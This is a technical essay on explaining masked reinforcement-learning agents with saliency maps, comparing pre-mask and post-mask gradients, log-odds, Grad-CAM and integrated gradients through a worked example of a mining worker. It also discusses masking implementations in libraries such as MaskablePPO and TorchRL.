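Some agents learn action values instead of policy logits. In Q-learning, the network's output Q(s, a) estimates the total future reward from taking action a in state s and choosing the best actions afterward. Later rewards count for less because each step of delay multiplies them by a discount factor γ slightly below 1. The agent usually picks the legal action with the highest value.

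Adding the same amount to every value in a state wouldn't change that pick, just as with logits. The difference lies in training. Lerma and Lucas note that anyone who treats a classifier's raw scores as its real output would need a loss function and target values for those scores. Q-learning has both. After the agent takes action a in state s, gets reward r and reaches state s', training moves Q(s, a) toward the target

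r + γ max Q(s', b), with the maximum over the legal actions b.

Adding g(s) to every value in each state s changes the prediction by g(s) and the target by γ g(s'), so the error stays the same only if g(s) = γ g(s'). The last step of an episode has no next state, so the target is just r and g must be zero there. By the same condition, g must also be zero in each earlier state that leads to that ending. Training therefore fixes the level of the values as well as their order.

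The gradient of a well-trained action value therefore measures how much expected reward changes when an input changes slightly. It doesn't explain the choice between actions, though. A nearby enemy might lower the value of every action equally, which would make it prominent in each action's map without affecting which action the worker picks. Taking the gradient of the difference between two action values removes this shared effect.

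The targets don't constrain every Q-value. If a mask always prevents the worker from building when it's poor, no training step fits Q(build) to a target in those states, and the maximum used to compute targets excludes it too. Q(build) is then as unconstrained there as an illegal action's logit, apart from the influence of shared weights. An agent that can try illegal actions and receive a penalty does get targets for them.

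Legal actions that the agent never tries also get no training targets of their own, so their values are extrapolations too. But unlike those of invalid actions, these values can enter the maximum, and the agent will choose such an action if its value is the highest. A saliency map of that value can therefore correctly show what drives the agent's behavior even if the value is badly wrong.

### Two checks

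The first check is to measure the illegal mass m in the state being explained, with the agent playing under its mask. If m is small, illegal actions usually have little effect on the map of a legal action's log-probability, unless an illegal logit has a very steep gradient.

The second check is to replace the illegal logits with random numbers and redraw the map. The agent's actions can't change, because the mask discards those logits. If the map changes, it depended on logits that have no influence on the agent's choice in that state.

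Replacing the worker's build logit with a random constant, here 0, reduces the illegal mass m from 0.5 to 0.2 and changes harvest's unmasked map from (1.5, −0.25, −2) to (1.2, −0.4, 0). The entry for minerals banked drops to 0, so it came entirely from build. Several random draws are better than one because each draw also changes m. A stricter version gives the random logits their own gradients, as in the last row of the earlier table.

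This test resembles one by Adebayo and colleagues, described by Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, which randomizes a network's parameters or training labels to see whether its maps change. An unchanged map is a warning sign in that test, but here a map of the agent's choice among legal actions should stay the same, so a change in the masked map points to an error in the code.

Neither check detects a common shift in the raw logits. Harvest's raw-logit map doesn't depend on m or on the build logit, so it passes the noise test even in the worker whose map is (2, 5, 0). Comparing the maps of several legal actions is more useful. In that worker, the maps for harvest, move and attack are (2, 5, 0), (0, 5, 0) and (0, 7, 0). All three contain at least 5 for enemy nearby, and that shared 5 doesn't affect which action the worker chooses.

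## What does saliency computed after masking report?

A saliency map computed after masking shows which inputs make an action more or less likely compared with the other legal actions, so both its pattern and its magnitude depend on which actions are legal.

### A contrast with the other legal actions

Because the masked probabilities add up to 1, the masked map (an action's logit gradient minus the weighted average over the legal actions) is also a sum of comparisons:

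∇ log π'(a) = Σ π'(b) [∇z(a) − ∇z(b)], with the sum over the legal actions b other than a.

Each term compares a with one legal rival, and likelier rivals count for more. Harvest has two legal rivals, move and attack, each with a masked probability of 0.25, so its map is

0.25 × [(2, 0, 0) − (0, 0, 0)] + 0.25 × [(2, 0, 0) − (0, 2, 0)] = (0.5, 0, 0) + (0.5, −0.5, 0) = (1, −0.5, 0).

The −0.5 for enemy nearby comes entirely from the comparison with attack.

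*ECSEL* (2026), a paper on interpretable classifiers, shows that with an ordinary softmax, a feature raises a class's probability only if its gradient for that class exceeds the probability-weighted average over all classes. In a masked policy, the average covers only the legal actions. An input can therefore raise an action's logit and still make the action less likely. For example, if a new input raised the harvest logit at a rate of 1 and the move and attack logits at a rate of 3, the weighted average would be 2 and harvest's entry would be −1.

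The map for move shows the same effect more clearly. No input affects move's logit, yet its masked map is (−1, −0.5, 0). More minerals nearby raise harvest's logit, which makes moving less likely. This map alone doesn't show whether the minerals lowered move's logit or raised harvest's. The worker behaves the same either way, because adding the same amount to every logit can turn one case into the other.

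Contrasts may matter more for agents than for classifiers. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (Zuo, Khan and colleagues, 2024) points out that a well-trained image classifier usually gives the wrong classes probabilities close to zero, while an agent's second choice can be only slightly less likely than its first. The researchers want explanations to answer "why this action instead of that one?", and they train a separate network to produce saliency maps that do this instead of computing the maps from gradients.

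### The same result for Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM produces a coarser map than an input gradient. It uses a late layer of an image network, whose output is a stack of small grids called activation maps. Each grid roughly keeps the layout of the image. The method has four steps:

1. Compute the derivative of the explained output with respect to every cell of every activation map.
2. Average the derivatives within each activation map to get one weight per map.
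3. Multiply each activation map by its weight and add the results.
4. Set negative values to zero and enlarge the grid to the size of the image.

Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, proves that a Grad-CAM map of a softmax probability is a weighted sum of differences between Grad-CAM maps of logits. Write E(c) for the map of class c's logit after step 3 and p(c) for the class's probability. The map of the probability is then

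p(c) Σ p(k) [E(c) − E(k)], with the sum over the other classes k.

The proof uses the chain rule to write the gradient of the probability as this same weighted sum of differences between logit gradients. Steps 2 and 3 only average, multiply and add, so the same weighted sum holds for the maps. One intermediate line of the printed proof has its sign reversed, but the final formula is correct. The result also holds for HiResCAM, a variant that skips the averaging.

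For a masked agent, π' replaces p. Illegal actions have a masked probability of zero, so their terms drop out and the sum covers only the legal rivals. Before step 4, the map of π'(a) is

π'(a) Σ π'(b) [E(a) − E(b)], with the sum over the legal actions b other than a.

Step 4 breaks this relation, so subtracting one finished heatmap from another doesn't give the contrast. Step 4 also removes regions that favor a rival. If it were applied to the worker's map, it would remove the −0.5 for enemy nearby.

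The algebra was published before the theorem. *Grad-CAM++* (2017) gives the gradient of a softmax score as the class's own gradient minus a probability-weighted sum of gradients, and Wang and Wang showed in 2022 that most gradient-based methods become contrasts between classes when applied to probabilities.

### Tests on image classifiers

Cai illustrates the difference with a photograph of a cat and a boxer dog. For the class "tiger cat", the Grad-CAM map of the logit also highlights the dog. The map of the probability doesn't, because the formula subtracts the boxer's map.

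Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated Wang and Wang's experiments. They compared plain logit maps with a "weighted contrast", which subtracts a weighted average of the other classes' maps, with weights from a softmax over those classes alone. In one experiment, they changed the pixels of test images by at most 0.003, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the direction given by each map. Across nine networks, following the weighted contrast raised the class's probability and the classifier's accuracy, while following the logit map mainly raised the logit. This result is nearly guaranteed by how the maps are constructed, since a small step along the gradient of an output increases that output.

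In a more informative experiment, they used a classifier of bird species and chose photographs where the second most likely species had a probability above 0.1. They kept only the regions that a Grad-CAM map marked as positive for a species and blurred the rest. They scored each of the top two species by its share of their combined probability.

| Species | Share in the original image | Share after keeping the logit map's regions | Share after keeping the contrast map's regions |
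|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 0.712 | 0.747 | 0.858 |
| Second most likely | 0.288 | 0.461 | 0.759 |

The contrast maps were much better at finding what distinguishes one species from its closest rival. Their advantage was largest for the runner-up, whose logit map looked much like that of the leading species. The test favors contrast maps, because a species' share of the top two's combined probability depends only on the difference between their logits. The same difference determines the choice between two leading legal actions, so the score also suits an agent's choice.

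No published study appears to have compared pre-mask and post-mask gradient maps on the same masked agent. Work on gradients under a mask, such as Huang and Ontañón's, is about training. The case for post-mask maps therefore rests on algebra and on results from classifiers. The algebra shows what each map measures, but not how often choosing one map over the other would change a person's understanding of a real agent. The classifier tests also use the same classes for every image, while a mask changes which actions compete from state to state.

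### Forced moves and near-certain choices

If harvest is the only legal action, its masked probability is always 1, so its map is exactly (0, 0, 0). If harvest and move are both legal, their probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3, and the log-probability map for harvest is

1/3 × [(2, 0, 0) − (0, 0, 0)] = (0.67, 0, 0).

A map can also be almost zero when many actions are legal but the policy gives one of them a probability close to 1. Suppose harvest, move and attack are all legal, and harvest's logit goes up or down by a constant while the logit gradients stay the same. The table shows the effect on harvest's maps. Its last column uses the log-odds, log [π'(a) / (1 − π'(a))], which equal the action's logit minus the log of the sum of the exponentials of the other legal actions' logits.

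| π'(harvest) | Probability map | Log-probability map | Log-odds map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | (0.0198, −0.0099, 0) | (1.98, −0.99, 0) | (2, −1, 0) |
| 0.5 | (0.5, −0.25, 0) | (1, −0.5, 0) | (2, −1, 0) |
| 0.99 | (0.0198, −0.0099, 0) | (0.02, −0.01, 0) | (2, −1, 0) |

The probability map shrinks as the action's probability approaches 0 or 1, so it has the same size for an action the agent almost never takes as for one it almost always takes. The log-probability map shrinks only as the probability approaches 1. Taking the logarithm therefore prevents the shrinkage for unlikely actions, but not for the near-certain choices that people often want explained.

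In a single state, the probability and log-probability maps have the same proportions, so rescaling them for display removes the difference. In preliminary tests, Lerma and Lucas likewise found that the two maps were barely distinguishable with Grad-CAM. In their example, the choice did matter for RSI Grad-CAM, which combines gradients from a series of inputs. The probability changes along that series, so the two outputs weight the steps differently.

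The log-odds map is the log-probability map divided by 1 − π'(a), and it is the weighted contrast that Eriksson and colleagues tested. It stays the same size however certain the agent is. Computing it from the logits avoids the division by zero that can occur when a computer rounds a probability very close to 1 to exactly 1.

A saliency map can vanish because harvest is the only legal action or because the policy strongly prefers it. Counting the legal actions distinguishes the two cases. When harvest is forced, its log-odds are infinite, and no change in the inputs can alter the action unless it also changes the legal set. When harvest has a probability of 0.99, other actions are still legal. If the logits kept changing at their current rates, raising the enemy nearby input by about 2.6 would make attack as likely as harvest.

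In Cai's example of the near-certain case, a classifier labeled a photograph as an axolotl, a kind of salamander, with a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵. Grad-CAM failed to highlight the animal when it used the probability but succeeded when it used the logit. Cai proposes explaining the sum of the logit and the log-probability, so that the logit still provides a gradient when the log-probability's gradient vanishes.

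This remedy is less suitable for a masked agent because, like the raw logit, the sum gives a map that isn't zero in a forced move and that changes when every logit shifts by the same amount. The log-odds map avoids both problems.

### Comparing maps across states

The next table keeps the worker's network and inputs fixed and changes only the legal set. All the maps are for harvest.

| Legal actions | π'(harvest) | Log-probability map | Log-odds map | Harvest logit minus attack logit |
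|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | 1 | (0, 0, 0) | undefined | attack is illegal |
| Harvest, move | 0.67 | (0.67, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 0) | attack is illegal |
| Harvest, attack | 0.67 | (0.67, −0.67, 0) | (2, −2, 0) | (2, −2, 0) |
| Harvest, move, attack | 0.5 | (1, −0.5, 0) | (2, −1, 0) | (2, −2, 0) |
| All four | 0.25 | (1.5, −0.25, −2) | (2, −0.33, −2.67) | (2, −2, 0) |

In the log-probability maps, the entry for minerals nearby ranges from 0 to 1.5, even though harvest's logit responds to minerals in the same way in every state. An entry may be larger in one state than in another because the agent had more valid actions there, so the difference doesn't show that the network is more sensitive to that input.

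Averaging saliency maps over a game has the same problem. Suppose harvest is forced in half of the states and competes with move and attack in the other half. The average map is (0.5, −0.25, 0), which mixes how strongly the inputs affect the choice with how often the worker has a choice. It would be clearer to leave out the forced states, report how many there were, and average the remaining states separately for each set of legal actions.

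Rescaling every map to the same maximum is only a partial solution. It discards the difference between strong and weak effects, can magnify rounding errors in near-certain states, and requires dividing zero by zero when only one action is valid. Log-odds maps remove the effect of the agent's certainty but still depend on which other actions are available. For example, the enemy's entry is 0 when the only alternative is move and −2 when the only alternative is attack.

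### Logit differences

The saliency map of the harvest logit minus the attack logit is (2, −2, 0). More minerals nearby favor harvesting over attacking, and a nearby enemy favors attacking by the same amount. The map is the same under every mask that leaves both actions legal, because other actions don't enter the calculation. An amount added to both logits cancels, and the map doesn't shrink when the agent is nearly certain which action to take.

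The drawback is that someone has to choose the comparison action. Harvest minus move gives (2, 0, 0), in which the enemy has zero saliency. Both maps are correct, but they describe different comparisons. If a person asks why the worker harvested instead of attacking, the comparison action is attack.

Without such a question, a common default is to contrast the chosen action with the most likely alternative. Eriksson and colleagues tested this version, and following it raised the class's probability, as following the weighted contrast did. For the worker, though, move and attack are equally likely, so a tiny change in either logit would determine whether the enemy appears in the map. The weighted contrast avoids this jump by averaging over both alternatives.

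Code written for classifiers can also select an illegal action as the rival. It typically picks the action with the highest logit other than the one being explained, which in the worker's state is build. The map would then be (2, 0, −4), and the bank balance would look like the main influence on a choice it doesn't affect. Applying the mask before selecting the runner-up prevents this.

A single difference map also compares an action with only one other legal action. Comparing one of White's 20 possible first moves in chess with all the others would take 19 difference maps. The masked log-probability map is the sum of these 19 maps, each weighted by the probability of the rival move.

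### How chess researchers score moves

Researchers studying Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine similar to AlphaZero, have also had to choose which output to measure, although they intervene inside the network instead of computing saliency gradients. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies whether Leela's policy network considers future moves. Like Chessformer, the network computes a logit for every pair of start and end squares. It masks illegal moves before the softmax, so its policy covers only legal moves.

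Jenner and colleagues selected about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved but a much smaller network didn't. They altered each puzzle slightly, for example by removing a pawn, so that the original solution no longer worked. They ran Leela on the original puzzle but replaced its activations for one square, in one layer, with those from the altered position. The score was the resulting drop in the log-odds of the best move.

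In layer 10, replacing the activations for the square where the player's next piece would land, two moves ahead, lowered the log-odds by an average of 1.88, enough to reduce a probability from 50% to 13%. The largest effect among squares not involved in the puzzle's key moves averaged 0.55.

Log-odds suit this experiment because Leela often gives its solution a probability near 100%. A fall from 99.999% to 99.9% barely changes the probability or its logarithm but lowers the log-odds by 4.6. Log-odds also exclude illegal moves and shifts shared by all the logits, unlike the raw logits that Litman used for Maia-3.

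Later work on Leela has kept the measure. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extends the analysis to moves further ahead and reports "log odds reduction", but describes it as a decrease in log-probability. The two can differ greatly. For example, reducing the log-odds by 1.88 from a starting probability of 99% leaves about 94%, which lowers the log-probability by only 0.05. The description is probably loose wording, since Cruz builds on the earlier method and reproduces some of its results.

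*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) also uses log-odds. It studies puzzles whose solution ranks first in one of Leela's intermediate layers but below another move in the final output. Log-odds can still be used for these rejected solutions because the network gives them some probability. The effects were somewhat smaller than in solved puzzles, which Sandmann and colleagues attribute to the correct move's lower starting probability. Effect sizes therefore aren't fully comparable between positions, even with log-odds.

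Cruz found a similar reduction in range in puzzles with two good moves, each with a probability of about one half. Replacing the activations for the square where one move would land consistently raised the odds of the other. This is expected of a contrast, since lowering one move's logit raises the other's odds even if the other's logit stays the same. When two moves share nearly all the probability, the log-odds of one nearly equal the logit difference between them.

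## Can a gradient map show why an action was forbidden?

A gradient map can't show why an action was forbidden, because the rule that forbids it runs outside the network and its result switches between legal and illegal rather than changing gradually. What a map of the forbidden action shows depends on how the programmer wrote the mask, even though the map can look like an explanation.

### A rule that changes in steps

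The mask is a function of the state. Users of MaskablePPO, a masked version of a common training algorithm, write this function themselves. According to SB3-Contrib's *Maskable PPO*, the function takes the environment and returns the action mask, which a wrapper makes available to the agent. In OpenSpiel, a library of games for research, the game supplies the mask. In the tic-tac-toe example in DeepMind's *state legal actions mask*, the mask starts as nine ones, and the fifth entry becomes a zero when a player takes the center.

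Zabounidis and colleagues describe such a rule in two stages, neither of which requires learning from pixels. The first turns the state into named facts, such as "on a staircase" or "next to a closed door". The second checks whether the facts permit the action. For example, descending requires a staircase, and opening a door requires a closed door nearby. Their rule also excludes actions with catastrophic results, such as entering lava.

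For the worker, suppose the "minerals banked" input counts minerals in hundreds, a building costs 100 minerals, and the bank holds 90. The mask's entry for build is 0 when the balance is below 100 and 1 otherwise. The derivative of this step function is zero everywhere except at 100, where it is undefined.

A saliency map takes derivatives with respect to the state's features, and the mask jumps as those features change. Huang and Ontañón call masking a "state-dependent differentiable function", but their proof holds the state fixed, so it doesn't cover these derivatives.

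Saliency software doesn't normally encounter the mask's jump between forbidden and allowed. *What modifications do I need to mask the inputs* (rllyryan, 2023) quotes MaskablePPO code that receives the mask as an ordinary array and converts it to true and false values. No gradient can flow back from those values to the minerals in the bank, so the program treats the mask as a constant.

### When the worker can afford a building

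If the bank rises from 90 to 100 minerals while the logits stay fixed, build becomes legal and adds its exponential, 4, to the sum. The probability of harvest drops from 2/4 to 2/8, so its log-probability falls by ln 2, or about 0.69. The post-mask map computed at 90 minerals, (1, −0.5, 0), has a zero entry for minerals banked.

Both results are correct because the map describes only small changes. No single slope can describe the effect of the larger change, since the average slope depends on the starting point. From 90 to 100, the average slope is −0.69 / 0.1, or −6.9. From 99 to 100, it is −69, and its magnitude grows without limit as the starting point approaches the threshold.

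Build is the worker's only illegal action, so crossing the threshold turns the masked policy into the unmasked one. Harvest's log-probability therefore changes by log(1 − m), the term from the illegal-mass identity. With an illegal mass of 0.01, it would fall by only 0.01. In the worker's actual network, the build logit would also rise by 0.4 as minerals increased to 100, which would lower harvest's probability to 0.20.

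Pre-mask saliency doesn't show the threshold either. The unmasked map for harvest has an entry of −2 for minerals banked, but that number comes from the slope of the build logit. If the game doubled the price of a building to 200 minerals and the network didn't change, every map at 90 minerals would stay the same.

Sometimes a rule depends on information that is missing from the network's inputs. Huang and Ontañón's agents receive each map square as 27 binary values, five of which encode an amount of resources as 0, 1, 2, 3 or "4 or more". If a building cost six, four resources would be too few and six would be enough, but both amounts would be encoded as "4 or more". No map over those five values could show the difference.

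A designer could try to get a useful derivative by replacing the step with a smooth curve. Multiply the exponential of the build logit by a weight

w = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b − 1) / T)),

where b is the bank balance in hundreds and T sets the width of the curve. With the logits still fixed, harvest's entry for minerals banked is −0.17 when T is 1, −1.55 when T is 0.1 and −0.005 when T is 0.01. The entry depends mostly on the designer's choice of T, and the smoothed policy sometimes chooses to build without enough minerals, which the real agent never does.

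### The network or the whole agent

The question "Why did the worker harvest?" can be about the network with the legal actions already given, in which case it means why harvest was likelier than move or attack. The post-mask map addresses this question and highlights nearby minerals. The question can also be about the whole agent, including the rules, and may then mean why the worker harvested when the network gave build a higher score. It did so because a building requires 100 minerals and the bank held 90.

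The network computes f(x, V) from the inputs x and the legal set V. The whole agent computes f(x, V(x)), where the rules compute V from the same state. Away from a threshold, a slight change in x leaves V(x) unchanged, so both functions have the same gradient with respect to x. Passing the gradient through the rule code would therefore add nothing to the map. The two functions respond differently only when x changes enough to alter the legal set, which raises the separate problem of recomputing the mask for altered inputs.

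A zero for minerals banked in the post-mask map therefore doesn't rule out that the bank balance decided the action.

### A map of the forbidden action

When the action "build" is illegal, a saliency map of its masked probability is blank because the gradient is zero. But the gradient of its log-probability can be nonzero, and two common ways of implementing the mask give different gradients.

If the code replaces the build logit with a large negative constant M, then

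log π'(build) = M − log S,

where S is again the sum of the exponentials over the legal actions. M has no gradient, so the map is minus the average logit gradient of the legal actions, or (−1, −0.5, 0). Nothing in it comes from build. Every other illegal action in this state would have the same map.

If the code adds M to the logit instead, then

log π'(build) = z(build) + M − log S,

and the map is (0, 0, 4) − (1, 0.5, 0) = (−1, −0.5, 4).

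The 4 comes from the network's learned score for build. This second map seems to give the right explanation only because its largest entry is for minerals banked, and the worker is short of minerals. In the altered worker whose build logit has the gradient (0, 6, 0), the same calculation gives (−1, 5.5, 0). A nearby enemy would then appear to be the main factor, although the rule still depends only on the price.

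Published methods and libraries use both forms. *Reducing Action Space for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Causal Effect Estimation* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) adds log m to each logit, where m is 1 for an available action and approaches 0 for a removed one. *Parametric actions model*, an older example for the reinforcement learning library RLlib, does the same but limits the logarithm to a finite number. Maze's *ActionMaskingBlock* adds the most negative number the 32-bit format can store.

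RLHive's *Source code for hive.agents.legal_moves_rainbow* masks a Q-learning agent's actions by adding minus infinity to their values. There is no softmax, so the masked value of "build" is minus infinity, but its gradient map is the same as the raw value's. If the code replaced the value with a constant, the map would be zero.

The table compares the results for the log-probability of build. Its last row shows a faulty mask that mcognetta reported in the code of Maia-2, a predecessor of the chess network Maia-3.

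| What the code does to build | log π'(build) | Map of log π'(build) |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces the logit with −10⁸ | about −10⁸ | (−1, −0.5, 0) |
| Replaces the logit with −∞ | −∞ | (−1, −0.5, 0) |
| Adds −10⁸ to the logit | about −10⁸ | (−1, −0.5, 4) |
| Adds −∞ to the logit | −∞ | (−1, −0.5, 4) |
| Sets the probability to zero, then takes the logarithm | −∞ | undefined |
| Multiplies the logit by zero (faulty) | −1.61 | (−0.8, −0.4, 0) |

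Multiplying a logit by zero doesn't remove the action, because the exponential of zero is 1. The worker would still build with a probability of 0.2. If all the legal logits were negative, the illegal action would become the most likely one.

### MaskablePPO and TorchRL

The MaskablePPO code that rllyryan quotes replaces illegal logits with −10⁸. The gradient map for the build action is therefore (−1, −0.5, 0), and the output includes no warning that this map is unrelated to that action.

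This map doesn't match a direct measurement. Near 10⁸, neighboring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 8 apart, so the computer stores build's log-probability as exactly −100,000,000. Raising minerals nearby by 0.01 and recomputing the log-probability doesn't change the stored number, although the backward pass gives a slope of −1.

MaskablePPO's policy accepts the mask as an optional argument. If a saliency program omits the mask, the policy returns the unmasked action distribution, and Harvest's log-probability map becomes (1.5, −0.25, −2) instead of (1, −0.5, 0).

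TorchRL, PyTorch's reinforcement learning library, also replaces illegal logits, but by default it uses minus infinity. This is the default in both version 0.6 (*Source code for torchrl.modules.distributions.discrete*) and version 0.11 (*MaskedCategorical*). The example in the version 0.11 documentation gives a masked action a log-probability of minus infinity. The gradient is still finite because the replaced logit is a constant, so the map for build is again (−1, −0.5, 0). A traceback in *ClipPPOLoss problem with MaskedCategorical dist* shows a later version computing the log-probability as a negative cross-entropy, which has the same value and gradient.

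TorchRL's masked distribution extends PyTorch's Categorical class. According to Debian's copy of *categorical.py*, the file that defines the class, its "logits" attribute returns normalized log-probabilities, so the name can mislead someone who wants a raw-logit map. Taking harvest's value from this attribute after masking gives the map (1, −0.5, 0). Getting the raw logit's map, (2, 0, 0), requires using the network's output before it enters the class.

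### Where undefined numbers appear

Masking before or after the softmax gives the same policy, but the gradient code can fail in only one of the two orders. TorchRL's masked distribution accepts either logits or probabilities. Given probabilities, version 0.6 sets the illegal ones to zero, divides by the new total, takes the logarithm of every entry and then replaces the illegal entries with minus infinity.

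The backward pass goes through these steps in reverse order:

1. The replacement sends a gradient of zero back to the illegal entry.
2. The derivative of a logarithm divides the incoming gradient by the probability. For build this is 0/0, which the computer stores as NaN, short for "not a number".
3. The division by the total combines the gradients of all the entries into one number, so the NaN reaches harvest, move and attack too.

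By these rules, even a legal action's map is undefined, although its log-probability is finite. One backward pass on a small example is enough to check whether an installed version has this problem. Supplying logits avoids it because the code then never takes the logarithm of zero.

Masking also fails in a state with no legal actions. If every logit is minus infinity, the softmax becomes 0/0, which gives NaN. If every logit is −10⁸, the softmax assigns equal probability to every illegal action, and the program continues without an error. The code in *Nan or Inf issue with ppo and action masking system*, a question on a user forum, avoids the NaN by treating a mask of all zeros as a mask of all ones, but this allows every illegal action.

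Someone might also want to explain a policy's entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability across actions. The formula multiplies each probability by its logarithm, so a masked action contributes zero times minus infinity, which is undefined. TorchRL avoids this by including only legal actions in the calculation.

### Agents that receive the mask as an input

The mask often comes with the observation, but it may not be passed to the network. PyTorch documents a default "action_mask" entry in TorchRL's environment data. A traceback from RLlib's newer example, in *Example for action_masking_rl_module broken?*, shows a preprocessing step that removes the mask from the observation. A saliency map over the network's inputs then has no entry for the mask.

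Other designs give the mask to the network as an input. Suppose the worker has a fourth input, "build allowed", which is 0 or 1. Raising it lowers the harvest logit at a rate of 1 and raises the build logit at a rate of 3. In harvest's masked map, the entry for this input is −1 − 0.5 × (−1) = −0.5. The build logit contributes nothing because build is still masked.

This −0.5 measures how the network responds to the flag while the real mask stays the same, though a flag near 1 never occurs in training with a mask that forbids building. It doesn't measure the effect of making build legal, which would lower harvest's log-probability by at least 0.69.

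The flag can also hide the influence of the bank balance. If the network uses the "build allowed" flag but doesn't use the balance directly, the balance's entry in the map is zero, even though the balance determines the flag. This happens because the flag is computed from the balance with the step function, whose derivative is zero. A large entry for the flag therefore shows that the network uses information about legality, but doesn't show which fact made the action illegal.

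A program can also differentiate with respect to the mask if it treats each action's mask value as a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the action's exponential. Let w be this value for build. Harvest's masked probability is then 2 / (4 + 4w), and the derivative of its logarithm with respect to w is −1 at w = 0. For any illegal action k, the derivative is −π(k) / (1 − m). Ranking illegal actions by the size of this derivative shows which prohibitions affect the policy most. The ranking doesn't show why any action was forbidden, but it could be useful for an agent with thousands of actions.

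Ordinary code may fail to compute this derivative. If the program adds the logarithm of the mask and limits that logarithm to a finite number, the limit sends back a gradient of zero while the logarithm has an infinite slope, so their product is undefined. In *Ppo centralized critic model with action masking*, a forum user passes the same observation to the network and to the logarithm, so an input gradient could pass through both.

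### Reporting the rule

The program that computes the mask already knows why build is illegal, so it can report the reason next to the map. For the worker, the report could read:

- Build is illegal because it costs 100 minerals and the bank holds 90.
- The unmasked policy gives build a probability of 0.5.
- If build were legal and the logits stayed the same, harvest's probability would be 0.25 instead of 0.5.

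The first line gives the rule, and the other two show how much it matters for this choice.

Most mask functions would need a small change to report why an action was forbidden, because a list of ones and zeros doesn't include the reasons. A zero for "build" could mean too few minerals, a missing required building, or both. If the conditions are named, like those of Zabounidis and colleagues, the function can return every condition that failed. It should also distinguish impossible actions from those the designer excluded as unsafe.

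A report of why an action was forbidden has to come from the code that made the mask, since the mask can differ from the game's rules. Huang and Ontañón masked only the choice of unit and the choice of attack target, so their agents could still select invalid settings for other parts of a command. A mask can also enforce a rule of thumb, in which case the report should name it.

Some masks have no written condition to report. Liu and colleagues use a neural network to estimate each action's effect on the next state, then remove actions whose estimated effect falls below a threshold. A program can report the estimate and the threshold. It can also compute a gradient map of the estimate, because a network's output changes smoothly where a written rule's would jump. That map would show which inputs push the action toward or away from exclusion.

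## Which mask applies when the input is altered or replaced by a baseline?

Some saliency methods run the policy on inputs other than the state being explained, and each of those inputs needs a mask. A program can keep the original mask, recompute it for every altered input, or compare only the actions that are legal both before and after the change. This choice can change the saliency map, and for some inputs the rules don't define a mask.

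### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced integrated gradients, which compares the explained input x with a baseline x₀, such as a black image. The method follows a straight line from x₀ to x and averages the gradient of the output F along the way. It then multiplies each average by the change in that input:

attribution of input i = (x(i) − x₀(i)) × the average of ∂F/∂x(i) along the line.

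The attributions add up to F(x) − F(x₀), a property called completeness. At any point on the line, the sum of the products for all the inputs is the rate at which F is changing, and adding up those rates along the line gives the total change. So an attribution of 0.3 means that the input accounts for 0.3 units of the change in the output. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) states the property for functions that are differentiable everywhere. Completeness still holds if F has a few kinks, but a jump in F breaks it because the derivatives don't include the jump.

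If the program keeps the original mask along the whole line from the baseline to the input, the masked log-probability of a legal action is a smooth function of the logits, so completeness holds. If the program recomputes the mask at each point, the output jumps wherever the set of legal actions changes.

Suppose the worker has 90 minerals in the bank, and the baseline differs only in having 110, enough for a building. Suppose also that the logits are linear in the inputs and the build logit is 0.8 higher at the baseline. With the original input's mask, build is illegal at every point between the baseline and the input, so harvest's log-probability stays at −0.69. The bank gets an attribution of zero, which equals the change in that log-probability.

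With a recomputed mask, the log-probability rises from −1.86 at the baseline to −0.69. The table follows it along the line.

| Part of the line | Build | Change in log π'(harvest) | Attribution to minerals banked |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 110 to 100 minerals | legal | +0.26 | +0.26 |
| Just below 100 | becomes illegal | +0.91 | 0 |
| From there to 90 | illegal | 0 | 0 |
| Whole line | | +1.17 | +0.26 |

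The attributions fall short by 0.91, the size of the jump. The jump equals −log(1 − m), where m = 0.60 is the unmasked probability of build at the threshold. Averaging the gradient over more points doesn't remove the shortfall. On a line with several jumps, the shortfall is their sum, so a jump up and a jump down can cancel and make the total look correct.

If the build logit didn't depend on the bank, every gradient on the line would be zero and so would the attribution, even though the output would still jump by ln 2. This breaks sensitivity, another axiom listed in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026). Sensitivity requires a feature to get a nonzero attribution if two inputs differ only in that feature and their outputs differ.

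Keeping the mask also has a drawback. In the reverse problem, we explain a worker with 110 minerals against a baseline with an empty bank. Build is legal in the explained state, so the kept mask leaves it legal even where the worker can't afford it. The bank's attribution is then −1.14. Adding four times the worker's shortfall (in hundreds of minerals) to the build logit changes the attribution to −0.26, even though, as shown earlier, such a term doesn't change the agent's behavior in any state.

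Lerma and Lucas argue that integrated gradients should use softmax outputs because raw scores can differ between networks that behave identically. Even with softmax outputs, keeping the original input's mask along the line from the baseline to the input brings back a version of this problem when the line passes through states where that mask allows illegal actions.

Lerma and Lucas also expect methods that follow a path to suffer less from vanishing gradients, since the path can include inputs where the network is less certain. This can help when the worker is 99% likely to harvest, but not when harvest is the only valid action, because keeping the mask then gives harvest a probability of 1 at every point on the path.

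### The legal set of an all-zero baseline

An all-zero input describes a possible state for the worker, with no minerals nearby, no enemy and an empty bank. If harvesting requires minerals and attacking requires an enemy, move is the only legal action in that state. The log-probability of harvest at the baseline is then minus infinity, so the attributions cannot sum to a finite change in log-probability between the baseline and the actual input.

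Sundararajan and colleagues note that most networks have a baseline where the prediction is near zero. An action that is illegal at the baseline meets this condition whatever the network computes.

In many games, an all-zero input doesn't describe any game state. In Huang and Ontañón's μRTS encoding, one of the five binary values for resources is always 1, so five zeros don't mean "no resources". Halfway between the zero baseline and the real input, the active value is 0.5, which also matches no state. The mask function uses the game state, not the network's input, so it can't compute a mask for either of these inputs. Reusing the original mask still gives a saliency value, but the network was never trained on such inputs.

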